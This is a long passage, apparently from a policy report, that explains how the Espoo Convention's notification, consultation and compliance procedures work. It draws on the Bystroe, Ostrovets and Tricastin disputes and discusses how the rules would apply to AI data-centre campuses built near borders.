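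The word "available" lets a government send a notice before it knows much. This is sensible, because requiring a full account of the effects would delay every notice until the studies were complete. But it also means that a very thin notice may comply with the treaty. A letter describing "a gas-fired power station, location attached, effects under study" would be close to the minimum.

The treaty does not prescribe a form for the notice, but UNECE publishes a standard "Format for notification under the Convention", so ministries do not have to design their own. The treaty also does not require a notice to give a project's size in any particular unit. A notice about a campus's power station would probably give the station's output, but it could leave out the number of chips and the IT power.

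### What silence costs

The affected Party must acknowledge the notice within the stated time and say whether it intends to take part. If it declines or doesn't answer in time, the Party of origin no longer has to send it the assessment documents, consult it, give it the reasoned decision, or tell it about later discoveries. According to UNECE's guidance, the Party of origin may then decide for itself whether to carry out an assessment.

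This rule is harsh on a busy ministry. If a notice arrives in August with a reply date in mid-September, and the official who handles such letters is on leave, then by October the state may have lost its place in the procedure, and the treaty provides no way to regain it. The Party of origin can accept a late reply, and a government that wanted good relations usually would, but it has no duty to do so.

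The rule also doesn't suit neighbours that only want to be kept informed, because the treaty has no such option. A government that wants to see the documents but doesn't plan to comment should therefore answer that it will take part. If it declines and asks to be kept informed, it has to rely on the notifying state's goodwill.

The foreign public's rights are less clear when its government declines to take part. Under Article 3(4), the detailed provisions on public comments across the border then cease to apply. But Article 3(4) doesn't mention Article 2(6), which separately requires the Party of origin to give the public in the areas likely to be affected an opportunity to participate, equivalent to the one its own public gets. A lawyer for a border town could argue that this right survives if the Party of origin carries out an assessment anyway. A government could reply that Article 2(6)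 refers to the public "of the affected Party", and that a state which declines to take part gives up that status for its citizens too. The wording slightly favours the town, because the drafters listed the provisions that cease to apply and left this one out.

### The assessment documents

If the neighbour agrees to take part, the Party of origin sends it the timetable for comments and what it knows about the project. If the Party of origin asks, the affected Party must promptly supply reasonably obtainable information about its own environment that the assessment needs. A developer can't easily measure background pollution in a foreign town, and its predictions for that town will be poor without local data.

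Appendix II sets the minimum content of the assessment documents. The right-hand column below applies it, with invented details, to a gas plant for a campus with 1,000 MW of IT power.

| Required content | Example for the gas plant |
|---|---|
| The project and its purpose | A 1,200 MW plant to supply a data centre |
| Where appropriate, reasonable alternatives, including not building | A grid connection, another site, a smaller plant |
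| The environment likely to be significantly affected | Air quality in towns on both sides of the border |
| Possible impacts and their significance | Nitrogen oxides reaching the neighbour in a west wind |
| Measures to reduce harm | Catalysts in the exhaust |
| Prediction methods, assumptions and data | The air-pollution model and the plant's yearly running hours |
| Gaps in knowledge and uncertainties | How much the campus will grow |
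| Where appropriate, plans for monitoring | Measuring stations near the border |
| A non-technical summary | Maps and a short account for residents |

The rows on methods and uncertainties may be the most useful to a foreign government. If its experts have the model and the assumed running hours, they can repeat the calculation and find errors, such as a developer assuming 4,000 hours a year for a plant that will run for 8,000. The Convention doesn't require an independent review of the documents, so the neighbour's check may be the only scrutiny from outside the Party of origin.

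The documents describe effects on the environment and any social and economic effects that follow from them. They must state the plant's purpose, but Appendix II does not require a description of what the operator will compute at the data centre.

### Comments from the foreign public

Both governments must ensure that people in the areas likely to be affected hear about the project and can comment or object. They must arrange for the documents to reach those people and the neighbour's authorities, and comments must arrive within a reasonable time before the final decision. Residents can send objections directly to the deciding authority, or the governments can agree to pass them on.

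These provisions give the right to comment to people in the areas likely to be affected. That limit suits effects such as exhaust and changes to river water, but it leaves a researcher in the neighbouring country's capital, 400 km away, with no right to comment on a campus at the border.

The articles on documents and comments contain no rule on language. Equivalent treatment should mean that a resident can read the documents, but the treaty doesn't specify who translates them, how much they translate, or who pays. UNECE recommends that neighbours discuss translation, cost-sharing, timetables and institutional arrangements before a case begins. Without an agreement, translation can use up much of the comment period. If the authority gives everyone 60 days and the translation takes 30, people across the border have half as long as people at home.

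Neighbouring states that frequently deal with each other can settle such matters in a standing agreement. South-Eastern Europe has a regional one, the Bucharest Agreement, though UNECE's agenda lists Croatia and Greece as having signed but not yet ratified it.

### Consultation between the governments

Once the documents are complete, the Party of origin must open consultations "without undue delay". The governments agree at the start how long these will last. They may discuss alternatives to the project, including not building it, and ways to reduce the harm and to monitor the results at the Party of origin's expense. They may also discuss any other appropriate matter relating to the project.

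That last item is broad enough for a neighbour to ask what a campus is for, who will rent the chips, or whether the campus will expand. The Party of origin can reply that these questions are not about the environment, and it can withhold information that its law protects for reasons of commercial secrecy or national security. Consultation therefore has some diplomatic value because it lets the neighbour ask, but it gives the neighbour little power to get an answer.

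The neighbour can argue for abandoning the project, but changes such as a different cooling system or a taller chimney are much easier to win, because consultations come after the assessment. By then the developer has spent money on studies and perhaps on land, and the government may already have publicly welcomed the investment. Governments are still working out how to handle alternatives well. Italy and Greece chaired a seminar on the subject at the Convention's working group in June 2026, according to the EU statements published by the Council of the European Union.

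### The decision, and why there is no veto

The authority must take "due account" of the assessment, the comments and the outcome of the consultations, a phrase the treaty doesn't define. At the least, an authority that issued the permit before the comments arrived, or without reading them, would break the rule. But one that read everything, disagreed, and approved the project unchanged could well have complied. The treaty doesn't require the affected Party's consent at any stage.

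The neighbour's main protection is that the Party of origin must send it the final decision, together with the reasons and considerations behind it. If Arcadia's experts found an error in the running hours and the decision repeats the old figure without comment, Arcadia has good evidence that nobody took its objection seriously. But the treaty doesn't require an answer to each comment, so a brief statement that the authority "considered all submissions" is hard to challenge.

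A dissatisfied neighbour can ask for negotiations. It can take the dispute to the International Court of Justice or to arbitration only if both states have accepted that method, either in advance or for the particular case. In most disputes, the neighbour's practical leverage will come from delay, embarrassment and both governments' wish to get on well over other matters.

A state that joins the procedure keeps its right to be consulted even if the notifying government leaves the Convention partway through. A Party can withdraw on 90 days' notice once it has been a member for four years, but Articles 3 to 6 still apply to any project it has already notified.

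### New information before work begins

If either government learns something new about significant harm across the border after the decision but before work on the project begins, it may have to tell the other immediately. This duty applies if the information was not available when the decision was made and could have materially affected it. Either government can then ask for consultations on whether to revise the decision.

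For an AI campus, that period could be very short, because developers are in a hurry and may start digging within weeks of getting a permit. The treaty also doesn't say how to treat a change made partway through a project built in phases. Suppose the operator decides, while the first building is going up, to double the power supply for the third. If the whole campus is one project, work has begun and the duty has ended. If the authority treats the extra power supply as a major change, the procedure may have to start again, provided the change meets the usual conditions for notice. The second reading is better for the neighbour, but the Party of origin is the first to choose between them.

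### Monitoring after construction

Either government can ask for a post-project analysis, and the two must then decide whether to have one and how extensive to make it, though they need not agree to one. Any analysis must include monitoring of the project and a finding on any harm across the border. It can be used to check that the operator complies with the permit, test whether the measures to reduce harm work, and compare the predictions with what happened. If the results give either government reasonable grounds to conclude that there is significant harm across the border, or that there are factors that may lead to it, that government must inform the other at once, and the two must consult on what to do.

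This monitoring can cover compliance with the permit, so the permit's conditions matter a great deal. If the authority limits a campus's generators to 200 hours a year, the neighbour can ask whether the operator has kept to the limit. Without such a condition, the analysis would have to rely on pollution measurements, which are harder to trace to one site.

### A timetable for one project

This timetable uses an invented case to show roughly how long the process might take. A developer plans the gas plant described above, 10 km from a border, and the Party of origin gives notice at the scoping stage. The Convention sets the order of the steps but not the dates.

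| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The Party of origin notifies its neighbour and informs its own public |
| 12 April 2027 | The six-week reply period ends, and the neighbour has agreed to take part |
| May 2027 | The neighbour comments on the scope and supplies air-quality data |
| 1 December 2027 | The documents are complete and go to both countries |
| 1 February 2028 | The comment period ends |
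| February to April 2028 | The governments consult |
| 1 June 2028 | The authority decides and sends its reasons to the neighbour |
| 1 September 2028 | Work begins, and the duty to share new information ends |

The procedure takes 15 months from notice to decision, but most of that time is spent on studies and public comments that the Party of origin's own law would probably require anyway. The consultation is the only step that exists because of the neighbour, and it takes three months here. Translation could add more time.

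Suppose instead that the Party of origin waits until the documents are ready and gives notice on 1 December 2027. The neighbour learns of the project nine months later than before and has no say in its scope. If it takes the full six weeks to reply, it confirms on 12 January, and its public has less than three weeks left to comment. The neighbour is still heard, because six months remain before the decision, but by then the developer has spent nine months refining the design.

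Faster national procedures would put more pressure on the time allowed for the neighbouring state. The six months from finished documents to decision would fit within Italy's ten-month limit, or the twelve months that the European Commission proposed for data-centre zones, if the limit runs from the date the documents are complete. If it runs from the first application, some stage has to be shortened, and consultation with a foreign government is easy for a minister to shorten.

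### How much is known about practice

UN Today's *When decisions cross borders* gives a total of more than 1,000 cases but doesn't separate notices that the neighbour ignored, procedures that stopped after a refusal, and cases that reached a full consultation. A thousand completed consultations would be a major diplomatic achievement, but the total could also include many unanswered notices, which would show only that ministries send them.

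The main official source on practice is a periodic review of implementation, which UNECE's secretariat compiles from the Parties' answers to a questionnaire. The eighth review covers 2022 to 2024 and was still a draft in June 2026. UNECE's agenda for December 2025 records that the Implementation Committee had acknowledged continuing problems with the quality and completeness of the answers. The Committee set up a small group to revise the questionnaire, with a budget of $10,000. Even complete answers would be governments' accounts of their own conduct, and a ministry that sends its notices late has little reason to draw attention to the delays.

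The reviews also come out slowly. UNECE's *Review of Implementation of the Convention* (2008) covered 2003 to 2005 and went to the Parties' meeting in May 2008, more than two years after the period ended. The eighth review was due at the December 2026 meeting, nearly two years after its period ended. A company could plan, build and open an AI campus before the Parties received the review covering the years when it applied for permission.

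The older reviews are useful mainly as history. In UNECE's *Review of Implementation* (2004), Parties of origin described "limited but diverse experiences" of formal consultations. The Convention had then been in force for only seven years and had fewer members than it does now, so the remark can't be used to judge how governments consult today.

UNECE's guidance, which officials drafted for the 2004 meeting, reports that neighbouring countries often disagree about which projects need an assessment, what harm counts as significant, how much weight an assessment should carry in the decision, and what part the public should play. These disagreements are hard to resolve because they come from national law and administrative habit, so two officials can both apply the Convention in good faith and disagree about whether the harm from the same exhaust plume is significant.

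Delegates were still arguing about unclear wording in 2026. Belarus asked for an addition to the draft eighth review, and the EU proposed different wording for part of it, stating that several Parties have difficulty because the provisions lack clarity. The EU worried that Belarus's version might serve as an excuse for poor implementation, according to statements published by the Council of the European Union. Both concerns are reasonable, because "significant" and "due account" are vague, and a government that would rather not notify can claim that the terms are unclear. The EU preferred to address the problem through exchanges of good practice and, if needed, more guidance.

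### Whether notice changes projects

The procedure's clearest achievement is to give a neighbour that takes part documents, a chance to comment and a reasoned decision. It plausibly also leads to better projects, but the evidence is thin. UN Today credits the Convention with helping countries to adjust routes, protect wildlife corridors and reduce noise before construction, but names no project. The bypass channel that Fantasia adds to its barrage comes from an example UNECE invented. Neither source shows how often real developers have changed a design because of a foreign government's comments.

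Even a real change to a project may not be due to the neighbour's objection. Suppose that, between the notice and the decision, the gas plant's developer moves the chimneys 3 km further from the border. The objection may have persuaded it, but it may also have been responding to residents on its own side, the national regulator or a lender, or have found cheaper land. Engineers also revise most large projects several times for their own reasons.

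The evidence that the notice caused the change would be much stronger if the change mainly helped people across the border, first appeared after their government had asked for it, and had no obvious advantage for the developer. A researcher could test this by comparing the documents produced under the Convention, including the notice, the assessment documents, the comments and the final reasons, to see when the chimneys moved and what explanation the authority gave. The researcher would still need to treat that explanation with some caution, since a government that wants to please its neighbour may credit it with a change that was coming anyway.

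Counting changes to projects can also miss part of consultation's effect. A developer who knows that foreign experts will read its study may choose cleaner equipment from the start, and the project would then go through consultation unchanged. Consultation may also help even when it doesn't affect the project. UNECE argues that cross-border assessments ease tension by supplying information before rumours develop. That seems likely, though the claim comes from officials who run the system, and there is no record of the disputes that were avoided.

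A better test would compare similar projects near borders, some with notice and some without. Power plants just below and just above the 300 MW threshold look promising. But there may be too few of them near borders to compare, and any developers who stayed below the threshold on purpose would distort the result.

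## What happens when a state does not notify

A state that learns of a project it was not notified of can respond in three ways. It can ask the Party of origin for talks, which may lead to an inquiry commission. It can complain to the Implementation Committee, whose findings go to the Meeting of the Parties. It can also treat the matter as a legal dispute under Article 15, which is the only one of the three routes that can end in a binding ruling.

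### The request for information and the inquiry commission

Under Article 3(7), a state that believes a listed project would do it significant harm can ask for talks. The two governments must then exchange enough information to discuss whether such harm is likely. If they agree that it is, the Convention applies as it would have after a notice. If they can't agree, either may put the question to an inquiry commission, unless they settle on another method. A Party of origin that was confident its project was harmless could therefore ask for an inquiry to confirm this, although a public UNECE brochure presents the inquiry as a remedy for the country at risk.

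An early request, like a notice, also protects the neighbour's place in the procedure if the Party of origin later leaves the Convention.

The commission has three members. Each side appoints a scientific or technical expert, and these two choose a president who is not a national or resident of either country, does not work for either, and has not dealt with the matter before. The commission's opinion reflects the view of the majority and must include any dissent. The state that suspects harm normally pays half the cost of the inquiry, and the other state pays the rest.

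Under the procedure in Appendix IV, the commission considers only whether a listed project is likely to cause significant harm across the border. It would be the wrong body to ask whether a project is listed. For example, two governments might disagree about whether to count a campus's backup generators together, which determines whether the generators are listed.

A reluctant government can slow an inquiry but can't block it. If it appoints no expert, UNECE's Executive Secretary eventually appoints one for it, and if it refuses to take part, the commission can finish without it. The time limits in UNECE's text add up as follows:

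| Step | Both sides cooperate | One side refuses to appoint an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the other side to appoint its expert | 1 month | 1 month |
| Choice of president | 2 months, by the two experts | 2 months, by the Executive Secretary |
| President's request to the side with no expert | None | 1 month |
| Executive Secretary appoints the missing expert | None | 2 months |
| Opinion | 2 months | 2 months |
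| Total | 5 months | 8 months |
| Total with the longest extension | 7 months | 10 months |

If both sides appoint experts who can't agree on a president, the Executive Secretary has two more months to choose one, which brings the total to seven months, or nine with the extension. These are the longest periods the text allows for each step, and two willing governments could go faster. But the talks before an inquiry have no time limit, and neither do some of the gaps between steps.

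Even five months is long when the largest AI campuses take under two years to build. Suppose a neighbour spots a campus on satellite images eighteen months before it opens and asks for an inquiry the same day. A ten-month inquiry would leave eight months before opening, and a five-month inquiry would leave thirteen. If the notification procedure that followed took fifteen months from notice to decision, as it did for the gas plant in the invented timetable above, the campus would open before the two governments had finished it in either case.

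Appendix IV does not require the Party of origin to stop work while the inquiry commission works, and the commission's opinion is only advisory. Under Article 3(7), the Convention applies when the two governments agree that harm is likely, but the article has no equivalent provision for a commission's opinion. A government that ignored a clear opinion would still find its position hard to defend before the Implementation Committee.

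### How the Implementation Committee works

Besides the likelihood of harm, the Implementation Committee can examine whether a project is on the Convention's list, whether the notice came in time, whether the documents were good enough, and whether a country's laws put the Convention into effect. A Party can start a case by making a submission about another Party. Belarus is the subject of a long-running complaint by Lithuania and has made its own submission about a barrier on its border with Poland.

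Private groups can't make submissions, but they can send the Committee information. If that information gives the Committee a "profound suspicion" of non-compliance, it can open its own case, called a Committee initiative. UNECE's *Report of the Implementation Committee on its fifty-seventh session* (2023) mentions several groups that had written to the Committee. Greenpeace France wrote about old French reactors, and Deutsche Umwelthilfe, a German group, wrote about a gas terminal that Germany was planning in the Baltic. Balkanka Association, a Bulgarian group, raised concerns about a mine in North Macedonia and several more in Bulgaria. Residents near a planned AI campus could send information in the same way, and they might well hear of the site before the neighbouring government does.

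The Committee can also look for missing notices itself. In 2008 it saw that Greece and Slovenia had notified nobody in 2003 to 2005, and that Austria and Hungary had each notified only once. It pointed to these countries' economic activity, population density and land borders, and asked for explanations, according to UNECE's *Report of the Implementation Committee on its fifteenth session* (2008). A low count doesn't prove a breach, but checking it is an easy way to find governments that may be neglecting the duty.

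The Committee does most of its work by letter. It asks a government for its account, may invite it to a hearing or informal talks, and sends it draft findings for comment. In 2023 Belarus had about a month to comment on findings about its environmental law. Committee members take no part in discussions about the country that nominated them. The findings then go to the Meeting of the Parties with a draft decision. Delegates can amend the decision but not the findings, as the chair reminded them in 2008 (UNECE, *Report of the Meeting of the Parties to the Convention*, 2008).

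The Meeting can declare that a state has not complied, recommend changes to its laws or procedures, ask for regular reports, and issue a caution, which is a formal warning. Article 14 bis describes the procedure as "non-adversarial and assistance-oriented", and the treaty provides for no fines or trade measures. The Committee can't cancel a permit or order a builder off a site.

The Committee can do little even when a government doesn't answer its letters. By 2023 it had sent Kyrgyzstan many reminders asking how Kyrgyz law defined a "major change" to a project. It decided to write again, with a deadline of 31 October, and to mention the missing reply in a draft decision for the Meeting of the Parties.

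The Committee's position on projects that are not on the Convention's list would help a government worried about an AI campus. The parties concerned must discuss such a project if one of them asks. Hungary wanted information about a goldmine at Muzhiyevo, just across the border in Ukraine. The Committee had no evidence that Ukraine had held the required discussions, and concluded that this was non-compliance, whether or not the mine was a listed project. A government can therefore break the Convention by refusing to discuss an unlisted campus.

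The other position requires notice in more cases. The treaty requires notice when significant harm is "likely", but the Committee holds that "notification is necessary unless a significant adverse transboundary impact can be excluded". It repeated this in 2023 about a large tourist resort planned in Ukraine's Svydovets mountains, 78 km from the nearest border. The Committee accepted that harm at that distance was not obvious, but thought significant harm possible because the resort was so large and the Tisza River linked the area to Hungary and Romania. On this reading, a government would struggle to justify not notifying its neighbour about a campus with a listed gas plant that discharged warm water into a river the two countries share.

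### Courts and arbitration

If negotiation fails, Article 15 allows a dispute to go to the International Court of Justice or to arbitration only if both states have accepted that method. If both states have accepted both methods, the case goes to the Court unless they agree otherwise.

An arbitral tribunal is set up much like an inquiry commission but has far more power. Its three members apply the Convention and international law, can proceed if one side does not appear, and issue a reasoned award that is final and binding. They can also recommend interim measures, which could include a pause in construction. Under the time limits in Appendix VII, an award could take nine months if both sides cooperate. It could take eighteen months if one side refuses to appoint an arbitrator and the tribunal uses its full extension. By then, a campus built quickly might be almost complete.

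A government has little reason to accept binding rulings in advance if it expects to build more large projects near its borders than its neighbours will. Romania, Lithuania and Italy relied on the other channels in the disputes described below.

### Ukraine's Bystroe canal

The Convention's first inquiry concerned a deep-water shipping canal through the Ukrainian part of the Danube delta, next to Romania. Ukraine called the project a renovation of the Danube-Black Sea navigation route and planned it in two phases. Work on Phase I began in 2004, and Romania asked for an inquiry that August. In July 2006 the commission concluded that the canal was likely to cause significant harm across the border, including to habitats for fish and birds. The inquiry had taken nearly two years, about twice as long as the longest timetable in Appendix IV, and Ukraine had already dredged part of the route.

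Romania took its complaint to the Implementation Committee in January 2007. On 28 December 2007, Ukraine made a final decision to go ahead with Phase II while the case was still open.

The dispute reached the Meeting of the Parties in Bucharest in May 2008. Ukraine's delegates first objected to discussing an addendum to the Committee's findings, claiming they had seen it only just before the session. The secretariat replied that it had sent them the English text on 7 May and the Russian on 13 May. Ukraine was more conciliatory on the substance. In a letter, its deputy prime minister, Hryhoriy Nemyrya, offered further consultations, a visit to the site and an independent review of Ukrainian environmental law. The delegation then announced that Ukraine would repeal the Phase II decision.

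The Meeting responded with a caution that would take effect unless Ukraine stopped the works, repealed the final decision and took steps to comply with the Convention. Ukraine repealed the decision on 11 June 2008, three weeks after the meeting ended. In October the Committee accepted that Ukraine had broadly done enough and decided that the caution should not take effect.

But construction and maintenance continued on Phase I. The Committee had understood the condition to stop work to cover both phases, but it conceded that the wording was ambiguous and that Ukraine could have read it as covering only Phase II. It asked Ukraine to assess the combined impact of the two phases and to consider alternatives to the whole project.

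An AI campus built in phases could cause the same difficulty. If the Committee's findings covered only the third building, the operator could keep running the first two and their generators while the governments argued about the rest. A neighbouring state would do better to complain about the whole site from the start.

Ukraine and Romania concluded a bilateral agreement on environmental assessment in November 2022. In May 2023 Ukraine sent Romania assessment documents for a new project to rebuild the canal's facilities, and Romania consulted its public. At its next session, which ended on 1 September 2023, the Committee concluded that Ukraine was still not complying, though it acknowledged that the war made compliance difficult. By then ships were using the canal, and nineteen years had passed since Romania asked for the inquiry.

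### Belarus's Ostrovets nuclear plant

Lithuania knew about the Ostrovets nuclear plant well before construction began. It complained about how Belarus ran the procedure and chose the site, which is about 40 km from the densely populated Vilnius region.

The Committee took an interest in the case before Lithuania made its formal complaint in June 2011. In January 2010 Charter 97, a Belarusian news site, quoted an expert who thought that the Committee might decide the matter by the end of the year and that Belarus might have to stop building. He expected the main issue to be that Belarus had given neighbouring countries late and incorrect information.

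Lithuania argued that it had never received assessment documents that met the Convention's requirements. In August 2013 Belarus invited the Lithuanian public to a meeting in the town of Ostrovets about the plant. According to The Baltic Course, a regional news magazine, Lithuania's foreign ministry objected to holding the meeting in Belarus and complained that Belarus had skipped the stage at which it should have presented the assessment in Lithuania. By then, the Committee had urged Belarus to answer all of Lithuania's questions.

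Construction of the first reactor began in November 2013. Lithuania dates Belarus's formal non-compliance from 2014, when the Meeting of the Parties held its sixth session. The Parties were due to make another decision in Minsk, the Belarusian capital, in June 2017, but they postponed it to an extra session in Geneva in February 2019, as Lithuania recalled in the Council of the European Union's *Non-compliance case concerning the Ostrovets nuclear power plant*.

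The 2019 decision dealt with Lithuania's main objection, the plant's location. Belarus's documents mentioned other possible sites and the criteria for choosing between them, but did not give enough information to justify choosing Ostrovets, according to Charter 97's *Belarus Recognized As Offender Of ESPOO Convention When Constructing NPP*. This is a serious criticism, since comparing alternatives is one of the main purposes of an assessment. But by then Belarus had been building at Ostrovets for more than five years. Its environment ministry responded that the Geneva meeting had damaged the Convention's credibility, according to the state news agency BelTA's *The decision of Geneva Meeting undermined the credibility of the Espoo Convention* (2019).

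The first reactor began supplying electricity in November 2020. On 11 December, the Parties reaffirmed that Belarus had failed to comply and told it to apply the Convention properly in future, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Parties to the Espoo Convention reaffirmed that Belarus had failed to comply*. The second reactor was running by the time the Parties met again in December 2023. The Lithuanian Ministry of the Environment's *Parties to the Espoo Convention have unanimously reaffirmed Belarus's violations* (2023) reports that they unanimously reaffirmed the violations and noted that Belarus had made too little progress. They also found that Belarusian environmental law did not comply with the Convention.

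Belarusian officials have since spoken, in 2025, of a possible third reactor at the site, according to a note from Lithuania in the Council of the European Union's *Environmental and safety implications of the Belarusian Nuclear Power Plant in Ostrovets* (2026). At the end of that year Belarus notified Lithuania of a planned radioactive waste store, with three possible locations, and Lithuania replied with 27 comments on what the assessment should cover. Media reports from the previous August suggested that Belarus might already have chosen the location nearest Vilnius and begun work there. If so, Belarus presented three options after it had already chosen one. However, Lithuania is a party to the dispute, and its note relies on press reports for this point.

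In March 2026 Lithuania asked other EU governments to press for a halt to any expansion until Belarus had dealt with the outstanding safety issues. Poland, Estonia and Latvia supported the request, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission closely monitoring implementation of nuclear safety recommendations*.

### France's ageing reactors

Governments disagreed for years about whether they had to notify their neighbours before letting an old nuclear reactor run for longer. A reactor that has run for forty years is not obviously a "proposed activity", and its owner may not be planning to build anything new. A working group spent three years on guidance, which the Parties settled in December 2020. The EU's members first had to reach a compromise among themselves, and their statement in the Council of the European Union's *Espoo Convention* (2021) stressed each country's right to choose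 its own energy mix.

The guidance soon mattered in France, which planned to keep 32 reactors at eight plants running past their fortieth year. The Committee examined in detail the first reactor at Tricastin, in the Rhône valley, more than 150 km from Italy. On 14 January 2021 Italy wrote to France, saying that it considered itself an affected Party and wanted to take part in a cross-border procedure. The Committee found no sign that France had replied.

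France argued that its law has no concept of a reactor's design life or a lifetime extension. French operators instead go through a safety review every ten years. The Committee considered this irrelevant, because the guidance takes a practical approach and does not depend on a formal expiry date. France's own nuclear regulator had written that the designers assumed a service life of 40 years, and that running longer would require new design studies or replacement equipment.

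The Committee also had to consider whether the work was a "major change". The regulator had described the safety improvements as "very significant", and on 7 July 2023 it expressly authorised the operator to modify the Tricastin reactor. According to the operator, the review cost an average of €235 million per reactor, which would come to about €7.5 billion for all 32.

France also argued that the modifications would have no impact across the border. The Committee relied on its earlier view that lifetime extensions can have such effects, of which it had reminded France in February 2022. France's argument seems reasonable if the comparison is with the same reactor running unmodified, since the work was meant to make a serious accident less likely and less harmful. But compared with closing the reactor after forty years, keeping it open adds years in which an accident could happen. The comparison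 with closure seems better for deciding on notice, because the neighbour's exposure depends on whether the reactor keeps running.

In September 2023 the Committee formed a profound suspicion that France had failed to notify potentially affected Parties, to assess the project's cross-border effects and to hold the talks Italy had asked for. This was not yet a finding of non-compliance. The Committee opened an initiative and invited France to a hearing in June 2024. By then more than two and a half years had passed since Italy's letter, and the regulator had already authorised the work.

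At the same session the Committee closed a similar case about Borssele, a nuclear plant in the Netherlands. The Dutch government had told authorities in neighbouring Flanders about its plans, but had not formally notified the national authorities of Belgium and Germany. The Committee agreed that the plans were for a lifetime extension, but found no profound suspicion of non-compliance. Germany had heard about the proceedings at a bilateral meeting in September 2012 and did not think Article 3(7) applied. The Netherlands has since consulted ten Parties that might be affected about keeping Borssele open after 2033.

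The neighbours' conduct may help explain the different outcomes. Italy asked in writing to take part and apparently got no answer, which gave the Committee a separate possible breach to examine. A government worried about a listed gas plant at an AI campus could also ask in writing for talks as soon as it hears of the site. If its neighbour ignored the request, the government could show this without having to prove that harm was likely.

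### Whether the findings came in time

In all three disputes, the formal conclusions came after the state had approved the project or started work:

| Project | Approval or start of work | Formal conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Bystroe, Phase I | Work began in 2004 | Inquiry opinion in July 2006 |
| Bystroe, Phase II | Approval in December 2007 | Decision of the Parties in May 2008 |
| Ostrovets | Construction began in November 2013 | Non-compliance from 2014 |
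| Tricastin 1 | Authorisation in July 2023 | Committee's suspicion in September 2023 |

Phase II of the Bystroe canal is the only case here in which the state reversed its decision. The Parties acted within five months of the approval, so Ukraine could still repeal it without abandoning a finished project. Timing may not be the only reason, since Ukraine also faced a caution at a meeting its opponent was hosting and was keen to show good faith. But Belarus would have had to give up a partly built nuclear plant, which is much harder for any government to accept.

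These cases are a poor sample for estimating how often the procedure works, because disputes reach the Meeting of the Parties only when earlier steps fail to settle them. If a government receives a request for talks and promptly sends the missing notice, the Committee has nothing to investigate.

Past complaints suggest that a government determined to build an AI campus could open it, and replace some of its chips, before the Parties considered a complaint. Romania waited sixteen months from its complaint to a decision of the Parties, and Lithuania waited about three years. The Meeting of the Parties normally convenes every three years, so a complaint that just misses one session may have to wait for the next.

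Politics can add to the delay. After the postponement in Minsk, Lithuania waited another twenty months for the Ostrovets decision. The Parties failed to close their December 2023 session and had to resume it a year later. At the resumed session, the EU had no common position on the decisions before the Meeting and its members voted individually, according to the Council of the European Union's *Espoo Convention* (2024). New compliance decisions were on the programme for the session of 1 to 4 December 2026, but UNECE does not appear to have published the results by 5 December.

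The direct consequences for the offending states were minor. Ukraine lost time on Phase II, wrote reports and accepted an outside review of its laws. Belarus had to report every year and faced repeated public criticism. Lithuania stopped commercial electricity imports from Belarus when the first reactor started up, which probably did more economic damage than any decision under the Convention. But Lithuania took that step on its own, and any state that buys something from its neighbour could do the same.

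### The case for assistance over punishment

Defenders of the Convention reply that critics are judging its procedure by the standards of a court, when it is meant to help states comply. The treaty's wording supports them. States are also free to leave, so heavy penalties might drive out the governments whose neighbours most need the Convention. Belarus has stayed in despite its anger at the 2019 decision. It may already have chosen the site for the waste store when it notified Lithuania, but the notice still gave Lithuania a chance to comment.

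Assistance also makes more sense than a fine when a government fails to notify because it lacks laws or expertise, or because no official knows whose job it is. In 2008 Ukraine set up a high-level council to coordinate its work under the Convention and prepared a notice about a hydropower station on the Dniester. The Committee arranged for a consultant to review Ukraine's laws, and the same year it chose another to help Armenia draft new laws.

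The results have been mixed, though. Armenia amended its assessment law again in May 2023, but the Committee still found fundamental deficiencies. By late 2022, the secretariat had spent ten years helping Belarus bring its laws into line, with EU money, and Belarus had still not adopted the necessary changes. Such long delays may be acceptable for legislation, which a parliament can correct at any time, but they are much less acceptable for a single building project, because the neighbouring state loses most of its influence once construction has begun.

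Help with drafting laws would also do little to stop a state from deliberately refusing to notify. France has an experienced nuclear regulator and long practice in environmental assessment, but it disagreed with the Committee about whether the duty applied. A wealthy state competing to build AI campuses would probably be in a similar position. It would benefit more from a quick, authoritative answer on whether it must notify than from technical assistance. An inquiry commission comes closest to providing that answer, but it can address only the question of harm, and the one completed inquiry, into the Bystroe canal, took longer than a developer may need to build a campus.

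## What a state may keep secret

Article 2(8) of the Espoo Convention leaves each Party free to apply national laws, regulations and accepted legal practices that protect information, where supplying it would harm "industrial and commercial secrecy or national security". This can be read narrowly, so that a government must send the notice but may leave out protected details, or widely, so that it may send no notice at all. If the same rule applied to AI campuses, the wide reading could leave a neighbour knowing nothing about one.

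### Withholding details or withholding the notice

The wording favours the narrow reading. The clause protects information and does not mention projects, which are the subject of the rest of the Convention. A government that relies on it should therefore be able to identify the specific information and the national law or practice that protects it. The layout of a power station's control room might qualify, but the station's existence hardly could if the developer has already made it public.

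The Convention's other duties can be met without revealing secrets. Officials can assess a project's effects across the border without disclosing what it contains, and two governments can discuss how to keep a plant from warming a river without discussing what the plant is for. The wide reading would have to cancel these duties too, which would be an odd effect for a clause about supplying information.

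The drafters also had a model for exempting whole projects. The European Community's first directive on environmental assessment, from 1985, excluded projects serving national defence and, in a separate provision, preserved national rules on industrial and commercial secrecy. The Convention, adopted six years later, has a similar secrecy clause but no defence exclusion. Two later UNECE treaties do exempt defence explicitly. The Aarhus Convention lets a government decide, case by case, not to apply the treaty's rules on public participation to projects that serve national defence. The Protocol on Strategic Environmental Assessment exempts plans whose sole purpose is national defence or civil emergencies.

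The best argument for the wide reading concerns sites whose existence is secret. Even a one-line notice about an underground command bunker would reveal its existence, which a law on state secrets could well protect. But the narrow reading would also let the state withhold that notice, because the project's existence is the protected detail. Very few projects would fall into this category, and the argument fails once the public knows about the site.

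In an inquiry or an arbitration, the governments and the experts must protect the confidentiality of any information they receive in confidence. The Convention has no similar rule for notices or assessment documents, so a government that wants to share a sensitive figure in them has to trust its neighbour to keep it confidential or agree on terms beforehand.

### The barrier in the Białowieża Forest

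The current argument over Article 2(8) is about a barrier that Poland built on its border with Belarus in response to a migration crisis. Poland accused Belarus of steering migrants there. Transitions' *A Barrier Against the Wild* reports that the steel barrier runs for 186 km and was complete in June 2022. LatestLY's *When Human Borders Harm Nature* gives July as the completion date and describes a 5.5-metre barrier topped with barbed wire and security cameras. Part of it crosses the Białowieża Forest, a UNESCO World Heritage site that the two countries share. The forest covers about 1,500 square kilometres and has large areas of undisturbed old trees and some 900 European bison.

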